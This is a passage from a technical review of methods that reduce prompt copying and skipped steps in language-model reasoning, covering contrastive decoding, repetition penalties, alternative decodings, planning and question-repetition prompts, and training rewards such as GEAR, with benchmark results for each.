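Standard contrastive decoding needs a small model that shares the large one's vocabulary, and Phan and colleagues point out that some models, such as Mistral-7B, had none. Several groups have therefore built the contrast from a single model. Other researchers penalize repeated text directly, or have the model write several chains and then choose among them. Most of these studies report only accuracy, so the methods' effects on copying and skipped steps mostly have to be inferred from how each rule works.

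### Contrasting a model with itself

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, compares a model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer. It converts the earlier layer's internal state into a score for every token, which the model normally does only after the last layer, and subtracts these scores from the final ones. This favors tokens that become more probable in the later layers. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual.

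In Distillation Contrastive Decoding, Phan and colleagues use a damaged copy of the expert as the amateur. They either switch off some of its attention weights at random (dropout) or store its parameters with fewer digits (quantization). The expert reads eight ordinary exemplars, while the amateur reads three with faulty reasoning, including one that adds 21 and 15 trees when it should subtract. The formula is the same as in standard contrastive decoding. Their GSM8K results were as follows.

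| Model | Greedy | Small amateur | DoLa | Damaged copy (dropout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.3% | 15.4% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.4% | 32.8% | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | – | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 12.7% | – | 10.4% | 15.5% |

The damaged copy clearly helped Mistral-7B. Its advantage over a small amateur is less certain, since the difference on the 13B model is five problems out of 1,319. The faulty exemplars alone probably don't explain the gains, because O'Brien and Lewis gained only one point when they gave faulty exemplars to an undamaged model.

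Phan and colleagues measured only accuracy, not copying. Dropout could increase copying, because it switches off some of the attention weights in the heads that copy. This makes the amateur model worse at copying, so subtracting its predictions favours copied text.

In Tang and colleagues' method, the amateur is the same model reading a partly blanked-out copy of its own reasoning. They use the model's confidence to decide what to blank out, measuring it at each token as the average of −log p over the most probable candidates. This average is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. When the model is unusually confident compared with its recent tokens, the program writes a meaningless placeholder into the amateur's copy.

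The placeholders leave the question intact, so the amateur can still copy from it but has lost many of the intermediate results. Subtracting the amateur's prediction should favour tokens that depend on those results over tokens predictable from the question alone. Of the methods in this section, this one has the clearest rationale for reducing prompt copying, but Tang and colleagues did not measure overlap with the prompt.

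With the settings from the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B also improved on three other competitions. It gave 12 more correct answers in 240 attempts on the 2024 AIME, 7 more on BRUMO and 8 more on HMMT. These gains are small, but accuracy rose for each of three model sizes on all four competitions. The computation per token roughly doubles, because the program has to run every token of the second version through the model's layers to store it. The paper nevertheless describes the overhead as minimal.

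### Contrasting different prompts

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes another approach, context-aware decoding, which compares the same model's predictions with and without the supplied context. Subtracting the predictions made without the context raises the score of every token that depends on the context, including correct inferences but also words that the model merely copies.

Shim, Chek and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this to chains of thought. The expert prompt has eight exemplars with reasoning, and the amateur prompt lacks some part of it:

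p(y) ∝ p(y | expert prompt)^(1+α) / p(y | amateur prompt)^α

Here α is the strength of the contrast, which O'Brien and Lewis call β. The table gives GSM8K accuracy at strengths of 0.5 and 0.8.

| Amateur prompt | Phi-1.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Only "A:", without the question | 26.9%, 23.9% | 42.0%, 34.6% |
| Exemplars without their questions | 30.2%, 26.3% | 38.9%, 43.2% |
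| Exemplars without their reasoning | 33.4%, 31.6% | 42.2%, 41.6% |

Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, did worse in every case, and Mistral gained less than two points at best. GPT-3.5 fell from 58.7% to 53.9% in the one setting the researchers could afford to test.

The last row is the most relevant to skipped steps, since an amateur model shown only bare answers should tend to answer immediately. Shim and colleagues hoped that subtracting it would produce more thorough reasoning. By their count, outputs averaged 6.11 sentences with ordinary decoding and between 6.06 and 6.09 with this contrast, so this rough measure shows no sign of extra steps.

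The models evaluated slightly more of their arithmetic expressions correctly with all three contrasts (61–63%, compared with 59%). But Shim and colleagues found that the expressions often contained the wrong numbers, which suggests that the models were translating the question into arithmetic less accurately.

### Contrasting the sentences of a question

*C3D* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep irrelevant parts of the input from distracting the model. It splits the context into sentences, called premises. At each token, the model makes one prediction from each premise alone, one from the full context and one from no context. Every prediction also uses the question and the chain so far. The grocery problem has four sentences before its question, so each token requires six predictions.

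The program then finds the most and least confident of these predictions and adjusts the ordinary one:

new logits = logits(full context) + α · [logits(most confident) − logits(least confident)]

The strength α depends on the entropy H of the most confident prediction:

α = exp(−H)

If the model puts all its probability on one next token, α is 1. If it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, α is 0.5. The program normally ranks the premises by the average of the highest raw logits, but uses α when these averages are all low.

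On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 25.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 34.5% to 38.0% for the 13B version. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 76.5% to 83.9% and from 81.7% to 84.2%. The 76.5% may be an unusually weak baseline, because beam search alone raised it to 81.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 200 questions from GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with an irrelevant sentence added to each problem.

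| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no irrelevant sentence | 49.0% | 68.0% | 79.5% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary | 35.0% | 55.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% |
| Context-aware decoding | 36.5% | 54.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| DoLa | 40.0% | 55.0% | 71.0% | 88.5% |
| C3D | 41.5% | 62.5% | 83.0% | 97.0% |

For three of the models, C3D recovered about half of the drop in score caused by the irrelevant sentence. The fourth scored higher than it had on the clean questions, so part of the improvement must come from something other than ignoring the distraction. The two Llama 2 models gained nearly twice as much as on ordinary GSM8K, which suggests that C3D gives some specific protection against distraction. But with only 200 questions, the 7B model's gain of 6.5 points has a standard error of about five points.

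In the same study, DoLa raised the distilled Llama model's GSM8K accuracy to 82.3% but reduced the distilled Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 6.7%.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the chains copied less irrelevant text. C3D could sometimes encourage copying, because it uses confidence as a stand-in for relevance. A model that sees a single sentence and has just copied the sentence's first few words will be very confident about the next word, whether or not the solution needs that sentence.

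The method also depends heavily on the confidence measure. When Zhang and colleagues ranked premises by α alone, GSM8K accuracy fell to 19.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 70.3% for the distilled Llama model, both below ordinary decoding. Yet the average raw logit is an odd measure of confidence, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the average but not the probabilities. Its threshold may therefore need adjusting for each model.

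On short questions, C3D was only 5–13% slower than ordinary decoding because the predictions run in parallel. Long prompts would be harder to handle because the program would have to store the trace separately for each sentence, and an 8,000-token prompt has about 400 sentences if they average 20 tokens. In GSM-Infinite, it is also often impossible to tell from a sentence alone whether it matters, because that depends on its links to other sentences.

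### Borrowing a shift from a small trained model

The methods so far subtract a weaker prediction from the model's own. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, instead add what a smaller model learned from reinforcement learning:

new logits = large base model + λ · (small trained model − small base model)

Each term stands for that model's logits, and λ was 1 in all their experiments. They expected this to work because reinforcement learning seems to change few token choices. When they fed 50 traces from a trained 32B model to its base version, the base model's first choice matched the next token at more than 95% of positions. The two differed mainly at words that start a check, an alternative approach or a return to an earlier step.

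They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models. The table compares it with running the small trained model by itself, which is the cheaper alternative.

| Test | 32B base | Trained 14B alone | 32B base with 14B shift | Trained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| MATH500 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 58.7% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

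The improvement over the 32B base model is large, but the trained 14B model alone achieves most of it on MATH500 and AIME. The combination runs 60 billion parameters per token, more than four times as many as the trained 14B model. The main saving is not having to train the 32B model.

RAST might reduce skipped steps by making a model more likely to check its work, which could catch the missing tip in the grocery problem. This is a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues report accuracy and the variety of solutions but not skipped steps.

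### Penalizing repeated text

The most direct way to prevent copying is to lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. The common rules for doing this define repetition differently.

| Rule | Effect on a token with logit z |
|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | Once the token has appeared, divide z by a constant above 1 if z is positive, or multiply if z is negative |
| Presence penalty | Subtract a constant once the token has appeared |
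| Frequency penalty | Subtract a constant for each time it has appeared |
| No-repeat n-gram | Forbid the token if it would complete an n-gram that has already appeared |
| DRY | Subtract 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2) if the token extends a repeated run of M tokens, for M of at least 2 |

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", is common in software for running open models. The numbers in its formula are the defaults. It doesn't match text across certain characters, such as colons and line breaks, to avoid disrupting formatting.

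All these rules can search the prompt as well as the chain, depending on how far back the software looks. A no-repeat rule that searches only the chain lets the model copy each sentence of the question once, while one that also searches the prompt blocks even the first copy.

In the grocery problem, a rule against repeating any three-word sequence, including those in the question, would prevent the false opening. The model couldn't write "price" after "The final", because "the final price" is in the question. But the rule would also block "$3.00 in delivery fees", which the chain uses correctly, and it wouldn't supply the missing tip.

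The rule is much stricter with real tokens. Suppose the model splits "$4.00" into four tokens: the dollar sign, "4", the decimal point and "00". After the dollar sign and "4", the decimal point would complete a three-token sequence from the question, so the rule forbids it and the model can't write the amount in the question's format. Even if the rule searched only the chain, the model could write "$4.00" when listing the tip but not again when adding it.

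Softer penalties can cause the same problem. Suppose the correct digit has a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.05. Subtracting about 2.9 from the correct digit's logit is enough to reverse their order. A frequency penalty of 0.5 does this once the correct digit has appeared six times, if the wrong digit hasn't appeared at all. DRY does it after a five-token match, when its penalty is 0.8 × 1.75³, or about 4.3.

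In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured how much DRY harms reasoning. They compared it with each model's default sampling and with their own alternative, which counts repetitions of long passages.

| Model and test | Default | DRY | Counting rule, change from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | +0.2 points |
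| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −1.0 points |

They explain that mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions, which DRY penalizes from the third matching token onwards. In one problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. On MATH-500, 58 of the 85 problems that Qwen3-4B lost under DRY reached the 8,192-token limit. The size of the loss may depend on the model, since Chen and Wang note that DRY's developers found almost no loss for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K (92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it).

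The study also included ten tasks that required copying from the prompt, in which the models had to include a fixed note in every record of a table or file. Qwen3-4B averaged 37.8% and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 24.8% with default sampling, but both averaged zero with DRY. The models put extra spaces into later copies of the note, so these no longer matched exactly. An n-gram count would record this as less copying, even though the models were still reproducing the note.

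The counting rule penalizes a token only when the same 24 tokens have led to it at least twice before. The penalty then triples with each further repetition. This prevents loops and avoids most of the damage to reasoning, but it doesn't prevent prompt copying, because the rule doesn't apply the first time a model copies a sentence from the question.

Most of these penalties were originally meant to stop loops. All the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped to some extent with greedy decoding, although larger models in the same family looped less. Mild penalties often can't stop a loop, because the repeated text's score advantage over other text keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed. In ten of the eleven models Chen and Wang tested, a presence penalty of 1.0 still left at least 77% of the test passages with no possible exit from the loop after up to 200 repetitions.

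Strong penalties fail for a different reason. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found that the frequency penalty did badly on long reasoning traces even at low values. A long trace uses spaces, full stops and common words thousands of times, and the penalty eventually stops the model from producing them.

Their own method, the Lempel-Ziv penalty, is based on file compression, which saves space by replacing repeated text with a reference to its earlier occurrence. The penalty lowers a token's score if the token would extend a repeat of recent text, and lowers it more when the repeat is longer or the earlier text is more recent. With QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, it almost eliminated loops on AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without lowering accuracy. The ordinary repetition penalty left loops in up to about 4% of outputs at low temperatures.

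However, the penalty looks back only about 540 tokens. Once a trace is longer than that, the model can copy from the question without any penalty. The penalty's good results therefore don't contradict the finding that DRY does damage, since DRY looked back 4,096 tokens in the main tests.

These results show that stopping loops and preventing prompt copying require different rules. There is less evidence on strict n-gram rules in text-only reasoning. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) tested n-gram penalties in models that process images and text and fill in many tokens at once. It reports that the penalties reduced repetition but often lowered accuracy too, probably because they forced the model to substitute other tokens.

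### Trying other first tokens

Penalties can remove text from a chain of thought, but fixing a skipped step requires adding text. In the most extreme case, a model skips the whole chain and answers immediately. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that the less probable continuations of such a model often include a chain of thought.

They give the model a question without exemplars or a step-by-step instruction, and take the ten most probable first tokens. The model continues from each one with greedy decoding, which produces ten candidate answers. To choose between them, the program averages the gap between the two most probable tokens over the answer:

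Δ = average over answer tokens of (p_first − p_second)

In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants 16 glasses. Greedy decoding from PaLM-2 Large gives $60, with a confidence gap (Δ) of 0.029. Several alternative decodings also give $60, but one that starts with "We can calculate" works through the discount and correctly reaches $64, with a Δ of 0.994. Majority voting would therefore choose the wrong answer, while selecting the answer with the larger Δ gives the right one.

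| Method on GSM8K, without exemplars | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Self-consistency, 10 chains | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Alternative first tokens, 10 chains | 25.1% | 63.2% |

Ordinary sampling helped less because it also usually started with a direct answer. Branching later also helped less on these problems because a model rarely recovers after writing a wrong number.

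Wang and Zhou read the selected outputs for 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88. This directly measures whether the model wrote any reasoning, but not whether the reasoning was complete. The method would probably help much less with a reasoning model, which already writes a long trace. It also wouldn't help with the grocery problem if all ten chains left out the tip.

### Voting among the longest chains

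Self-consistency fails when most chains skip the same step. One variation counts only the answers from the chains with the most steps. Suppose a model writes ten chains for the grocery problem. Six stop at $53 after three steps, and four add the tip and reach $57. A vote over all ten chains gives $53, but a vote over the four longest gives $57.

Because a program counts steps by counting lines or sentences, the method could favour copying. A chain that copies four sentences from the question and then stops at $53 has more sentences than a concise, complete one. The method also relies on longer chains being better. For reasoning models, voting among the longest traces could make the answers worse, given what *Don't Overthink it* found about them.

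### Searching with a step-level scorer

A search can also choose between steps before a chain is finished. The model writes several possible next steps, a scorer rates each one, and the program continues only from the highest-rated ones. The scorer may be a separate model or the same model with a different prompt. If the program keeps five partial chains and tries four continuations of each, an eight-step solution requires about 160 candidate steps, as much text as 20 full chains, plus a rating for each step.

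Whether this prevents skipped steps depends on what the scorer checks. In the grocery chain, "$50 + $3 = $53" is correct, so a scorer that checks only whether each line is true would accept it. The error appears when the chain gives $53 as the final price. To catch it, the scorer has to compare the chain with the question and detect that the tip was not used.

An imperfect scorer may help only a little, as the small gain from Ye and colleagues' error classifier suggests. One reason is that it can reject correct steps. If it rejects about 7% of them, roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected its own, a solution with 20 correct steps would contain one or two false alarms on average. A search can still succeed despite some false alarms if it has good alternatives, but it may also replace a correct, unusual step with a more conventional wrong one.

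### Forcing the model to continue

Forced continuation is the simplest response to a chain of thought that stops too soon. When the model produces the token that ends its reasoning, the program removes it, adds a word such as "Wait", and lets the model continue. In the grocery example, this gives the model another chance to add the tip, but it won't help if the model left the tip out because it doesn't classify tips as fees.

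The closest evidence on forced continuation in the studies above comes from Hao and colleagues, whose reminder to look back at the question helped two reasoning models recover from failed traces. Their reminder was added halfway through a trace, whereas forced continuation acts at the end and also applies to correct traces. A model with nothing left to calculate may restate the question, repeat itself or abandon a correct answer. A fair test would count both the wrong answers that forced continuation corrects and the correct answers it loses.

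### Cost and access

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how they work. The costs below are relative to one ordinary chain.

| Method | Extra computation | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Scores from earlier layers; 2–24% slower in Zhang and colleagues' tests | Internal states |
| Damaged copy | A second pass through the model | Weights and all logits |
| Weakened reasoning or a different prompt | A second pass through the model | All logits |
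| C3D | One prediction per sentence, plus two | All logits |
| RAST | Two smaller models | All logits from three models with one vocabulary |
| Repetition penalties | Almost none | Control over token scores |
| Alternative first tokens | About ten chains | Leading tokens and their probabilities |
| Voting among the longest chains | Often 10 to 40 chains | Text only |
| Step-level search | Many partial chains and ratings | Ability to continue from a partial chain |
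| Forced continuation | The added tokens | Ability to edit and continue the trace |

Anyone with an open-weight model can use all of these decoding changes. With a closed model, the developer's interface determines which ones are available. Voting by length needs the least access, but it becomes difficult if the developer hides the reasoning trace, because the length of the final answer is a poor guide to the number of reasoning steps.

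## Can prompts or training reduce the two failures?

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works even with models that users can access only through text. Some prompts ask for a plan so that the model doesn't skip steps. Others make it reread or restate the question, which is itself a form of copying. Training takes more work and requires the model's weights, but it can reward or penalize copying directly.

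### Asking for a plan

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. A longer version adds instructions to extract the relevant variables with their numbers and to calculate intermediate results. They reason that a model that leaves out a quantity will probably also leave out the step that uses it. In the grocery problem, a list of variables should include the $4 tip, which never appeared in PaLM 62B's output.

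They tested both prompts with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems by type.

| Prompt | Accuracy, full test set | Wrong answers in 100 | Missing step | Misunderstanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 56.4% | 46 | 12 | 27 | 7 |
| Plan | 58.2% | 43 | 10 | 26 | 7 |
| Plan and variables | 59.3% | 39 | 7 | 27 | 5 |

Missing-step errors fell with each version of the prompt while misunderstandings hardly changed, as intended, but the sample is too small to confirm the effect. Even if the longer prompt removed the error from five problems and introduced it in none, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. The sample also overstates the prompt's benefit, since wrong answers fell by 7 percentage points in the sample but only 2.9 across the full test set.

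When the prompt asked the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem, but did not mention a plan, accuracy fell to 50.5%. Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate variables raised it to 54.8%, still below the accuracy with the ordinary prompt.

The accuracy gain has mostly disappeared in later tests. In *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the longer prompt scored 79.3% and the step-by-step instruction 78.9% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while with GPT-4 they scored 94.3% and 94.6%. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) found that a different wording of the planning prompt scored about three points lower than the step-by-step instruction with both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

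Zhong and colleagues' own method uses three prompts. The model first identifies the core question, then lists the facts that bear on it, and finally solves the problem using both as hints. Accuracy rose to 82.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97.1% with GPT-4. Merging the three prompts into one worked nearly as well.

On 300 GSM8K problems labelled by hand, this method reduced GPT-3.5's missing-step errors from 12 to 3. This is unlikely to be chance, because the p-value is at most 0.035 however the errors overlap. But this sample is even less typical than the previous one. Total errors fell from 82 to 44, mostly because misunderstandings fell from 64 to 39. That is a drop of almost 13 errors per 100 problems, compared with 3.4 per 100 on the full test set, so the real reduction in missing steps is probably smaller.

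### Repeating the question

A model can also skip a step because it overlooks part of the question. *EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) gives an example in which Kelly has 5 quarters and 2 dimes and buys a drink for 55 cents. With the usual instruction, the model adds up the coins and answers 145 cents, ignoring the purchase. When the prompt says "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step", the model restates the purchase, subtracts 55 and correctly answers 90.

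Restating the question in this way raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.1% to 82.6%. For an older model, code-davinci-002, the effect depended on the exact wording. Asking it to "repeat" the question lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 44.6%, while asking it to "reiterate" the question raised it to 51.1%.

Mekala and colleagues got similar results when they put a rephrased question into the prompt themselves. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a second version of the question in the text, whether or not the model wrote it. Accuracy dropped slightly as they added more versions.

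Xu and colleagues use the simplest form of this idea. Their prompt gives the question, then "Read the question again:", then the question a second time. This could help because most language models read in one direction, so the representation of each token can depend only on earlier tokens. Word problems usually state what to find at the end, after the facts. In the second copy, the representation of each fact can also depend on the full question from the first copy.

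The table shows GSM8K accuracy with the step-by-step instruction and no exemplars.

| Model | Question once | Question twice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 22.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.7% | 56.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 93.8% |

Accuracy rose for every model, but only Llama 2 70B's gain was large. ChatGPT's copying rose along with its accuracy, as its chains reproduced more of the question's n-grams at every length from one to four. The share of Llama 2's attention that went to the question while it generated its chains rose from 0.32 to 0.40, but some increase was likely anyway because the prompt contained twice as many question tokens.

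The benefit peaked at two or three readings and then declined. Xu and colleagues measured the probability Llama 2 assigned to repeating the question and to giving the correct solution. With more readings, the question became steadily more probable, while the correct solution became less probable overall, except at two readings. They suggest that several copies of the question act as exemplars, leading the model to produce another copy instead of an answer. This fits the earlier finding that text becomes more probable each time it recurs.

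In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gains.

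When the models reasoned step by step, however, repeating the prompt helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues counted any difference with a p-value below 0.1 as significant, so chance alone would produce about three such differences. They expected a small effect because a chain of thought often starts by restating the question. If that is right, repeating the prompt adds little for a reasoning model.

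What the prompt repeats may also matter. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, three or five times, in tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, exact repetition changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. These tasks need much less step-by-step calculation than GSM8K, so the results are weak evidence about word problems.

### Why restating can help when heavy copying goes with failure

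The results on restating seem to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that heavy copying is associated with wrong answers. Much of the difference comes from the prompts, since the average GSM8K question has 47 words, while a long GSM-Infinite prompt is mostly distractor text.

A model that deliberately restates the question also repeats it only once before starting on the solution, whereas a model that copies from a long prompt may have no clear point at which to stop. Having a clear stopping point could matter more than whether every copied sentence is relevant. In Mekala and colleagues' tests on questions with irrelevant text, restating still helped even though the model copied that text too.

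Putting the second copy in the prompt saves output tokens, and the model can process the whole input in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in response time except with Anthropic's models on very long requests. They note that repeating a very long prompt may be impossible and suggest repeating only parts of it. For GSM-Infinite, the obvious part to repeat is the final question, which would add only a few dozen tokens but would not help the model find the relevant facts.

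### Rewarding relevant copying

Fang and colleagues tried to train models to copy more selectively. Their method, GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), adds two terms to the usual reward for a correct answer:

R = R_acc + 0.1 × Overlap_3(y‖key evidence) − 0.3 × Overlap_3(y‖distractor text)

Here R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and y is the reasoning trace. The distractor term ignores 3-grams that also occur in the key evidence, so the model doesn't lose reward for using that evidence's wording. A correct trace with a 20% overlap with the key evidence and a 30% overlap with the distractor text gets a reward of 1 + 0.02 − 0.09 = 0.93.

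A correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so copying the right text can never make up for a wrong answer. But the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts with higher rewards. If all eight are correct, their rewards differ only in the overlap terms, so even small weights on those terms can have a considerable effect on easy problems.

The reward requires data with the key evidence already marked. Of the 3,200 training problems, 1,000 came from GSM-Infinite and 1,000 from PhantomWiki, a program that writes fictional encyclopedias and questions about them. Both programs record which sentences matter. For the other 1,200, Fang and colleagues picked one to three short passages from a web document and had a language model write a question about them. They kept the question only if a model could answer it from those passages alone. This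 check doesn't rule out useful evidence elsewhere in the document, so the penalty may sometimes apply to relevant text.

Researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and tested them on five other benchmarks. These are the average scores with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward only | Accuracy and key evidence | All three terms |
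|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement, but the full reward added 2.1 to 4.6 points. At 32,000 tokens, it added 1.5 to 2.8 points. Fang and colleagues conclude that the method helps more as prompts get longer, but the averages at the two lengths don't cover the same benchmarks, because one of the five has only long prompts. On the four benchmarks available at both lengths, the advantage grew for two models but shrank from 1.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

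Training with the full reward reduced copying, as intended. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's overlap on Ruler fell from 35.7% with accuracy-only training to 27.0% with the full reward, and its average trace shrank from 2,808 to 2,066 tokens. Multiplying overlap by trace length gives a rough estimate of the copied text, which fell from about 1,000 tokens per trace to 560.

It is less clear whether the drop in copying caused the gain in accuracy. On LongBench-v2, a set of varied questions about long documents, the same model's overlap fell from 27.2% to 22.6% with the full reward. Its score at 32,000 tokens was 61.3, compared with 60.4 after accuracy-only training. But the version trained with only the extra reward for key evidence copied the most, at 28.5%, and scored highest, at 62.1. These differences are small and may be due to chance, since Fang and colleagues report only one score for each setting.

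### Each overlap term did harm on its own

All three models performed worse when training rewarded overlap with key evidence, without the distractor penalty, than when it rewarded accuracy alone. The 9B model's average at 128,000 tokens fell from 70.2 to 61.9. Its score on GraphWalks, which requires following paths through a network described in text, fell from 86.0 to 60.8.

Fang and colleagues explain that a model can get this reward by copying everything. But that strategy works poorly under the formula, because copied distractor text adds windows that mostly don't match the key evidence. Repeating the key evidence would get a higher reward, since every repetition counts. We would expect either strategy to lengthen the traces. On Ruler, the 35B model's traces grew from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, while its overlap rate barely rose.

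With the penalty alone, the 9B model's average score at 32,000 tokens fell to 72.0, compared with 78.5 for accuracy-only training. The paper suggests that the penalty discouraged all copying, including the useful kind.

With both terms, the result depended on their weights.

| Weight on key evidence | Weight on distractor text | Average, Qwen3.5-9B at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
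| 0 | 0.3 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 73.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 78.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 81.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 78.6 |

The method helped only when the penalty was at least three times as large as the reward. With equal weights, it did no better than accuracy-only training. Choosing the best setting may have slightly inflated the 9B model's score of 81.3, since this table uses the same benchmarks as the main results. The gains for the two larger models are more convincing because the same weights worked for them too. N-gram length mattered less, with averages of 80.0 for five tokens and 79.8 for ten.

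A lower overlap rate isn't always an improvement. When given the list of nonsense words, the untrained model copied them until it ran out of tokens. After accuracy-only training, the model named some likely candidates for the three most frequent words, then repeated one of them, "hldjac", until it reached the same 16,384-token limit. Its overlap with the prompt was 0% because the list never repeats that word several times in a row.

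Other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent loops. When Pipis and colleagues compared two Phi-4 reasoning models, the one with additional reinforcement learning looped about as much as the one without.

The model trained with the full GEAR reward found the three words in 2,920 tokens, with an overlap of 0.6%. In the published excerpt, the model describes a procedure for counting the words and then gives the answer without showing the counts. A reader can't tell whether it counted internally or guessed from a general impression. Less copying can therefore leave more steps unwritten, and Fang and colleagues did not measure skipped steps.

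### Masking parts of the training solutions

Training that doesn't measure copying can also make a model rely more on the question. When a model learns from written solutions, every earlier step it sees is correct, so it can often predict the next token from the last few tokens. But those tokens may be wrong when the model writes its own solutions.

*Masked Thought* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) hides part of the solution during training. For GSM8K, it replaces 40% of the solution's tokens with a mask or a random token, but still trains the model to predict the original text. The question stays intact, so it is the most reliable source of information.

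In one test problem, a woman has 16 eggs and eats three. Chen and colleagues started the solution with "16 − n", tried every digit from 0 to 9 for n, and let the model continue. A model with ordinary training always used the number in the solution, even when it contradicted the question. A model trained with random replacement tokens used the number in the question and calculated 16 − 3 every time. A model trained with mask tokens did so in 40% of cases. This is only one problem, but in tests on 300 others, answers also depended more on the numbers in the question.

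Masking raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.6% to 47.1%. On GSM-IC, the version with irrelevant sentences, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.2%. Training on extra solutions the model wrote itself gave similar accuracy on GSM8K, 47.6%, but only 52.2% on GSM-IC. Masking therefore seems to give some protection against distraction beyond its general improvement in accuracy.

GPT-4 sorted the errors on 300 problems. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

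| Training | All errors | One step missing | Misunderstanding or incoherent | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 173 | 27 | 135 | 10 |
| With the model's own solutions | 151 | 18 | 117 | 16 |
| With masking | 151 | 23 | 113 | 15 |

The whole improvement from masking comes from fewer misunderstandings and incoherent chains. Chen and colleagues write that missing-step and arithmetic errors increased, and suggest that these minor errors appear once the model understands the question. That is plausible for arithmetic errors, but missing-step errors fell slightly, from 27 to 23 (15.6% to 15.2% of all errors), a change well within chance. The error labels may also be unreliable, since Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 labeled three times as many arithmetic errors as people did in the same GSM8K answers.

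### Prompts and training compared with decoding

The table compares these remedies with contrastive decoding, the decoding change with the most evidence on both failures.

| Remedy | Cost | Access required | Effect on copying | Missing-step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning prompt | Slightly longer prompt | Text only | Not measured | 12 → 7 in 100 problems |
| Extracting the facts first | Up to three prompts | Text only | Not measured | 12 → 3 in 300 |
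| Repeating the question | Longer prompt | Text only | More of the question in the chain | Not measured |
| GEAR | Reinforcement learning, then shorter traces | Weights and marked evidence | Overlap on Ruler down from 35.7% to 27.0% | Not measured |
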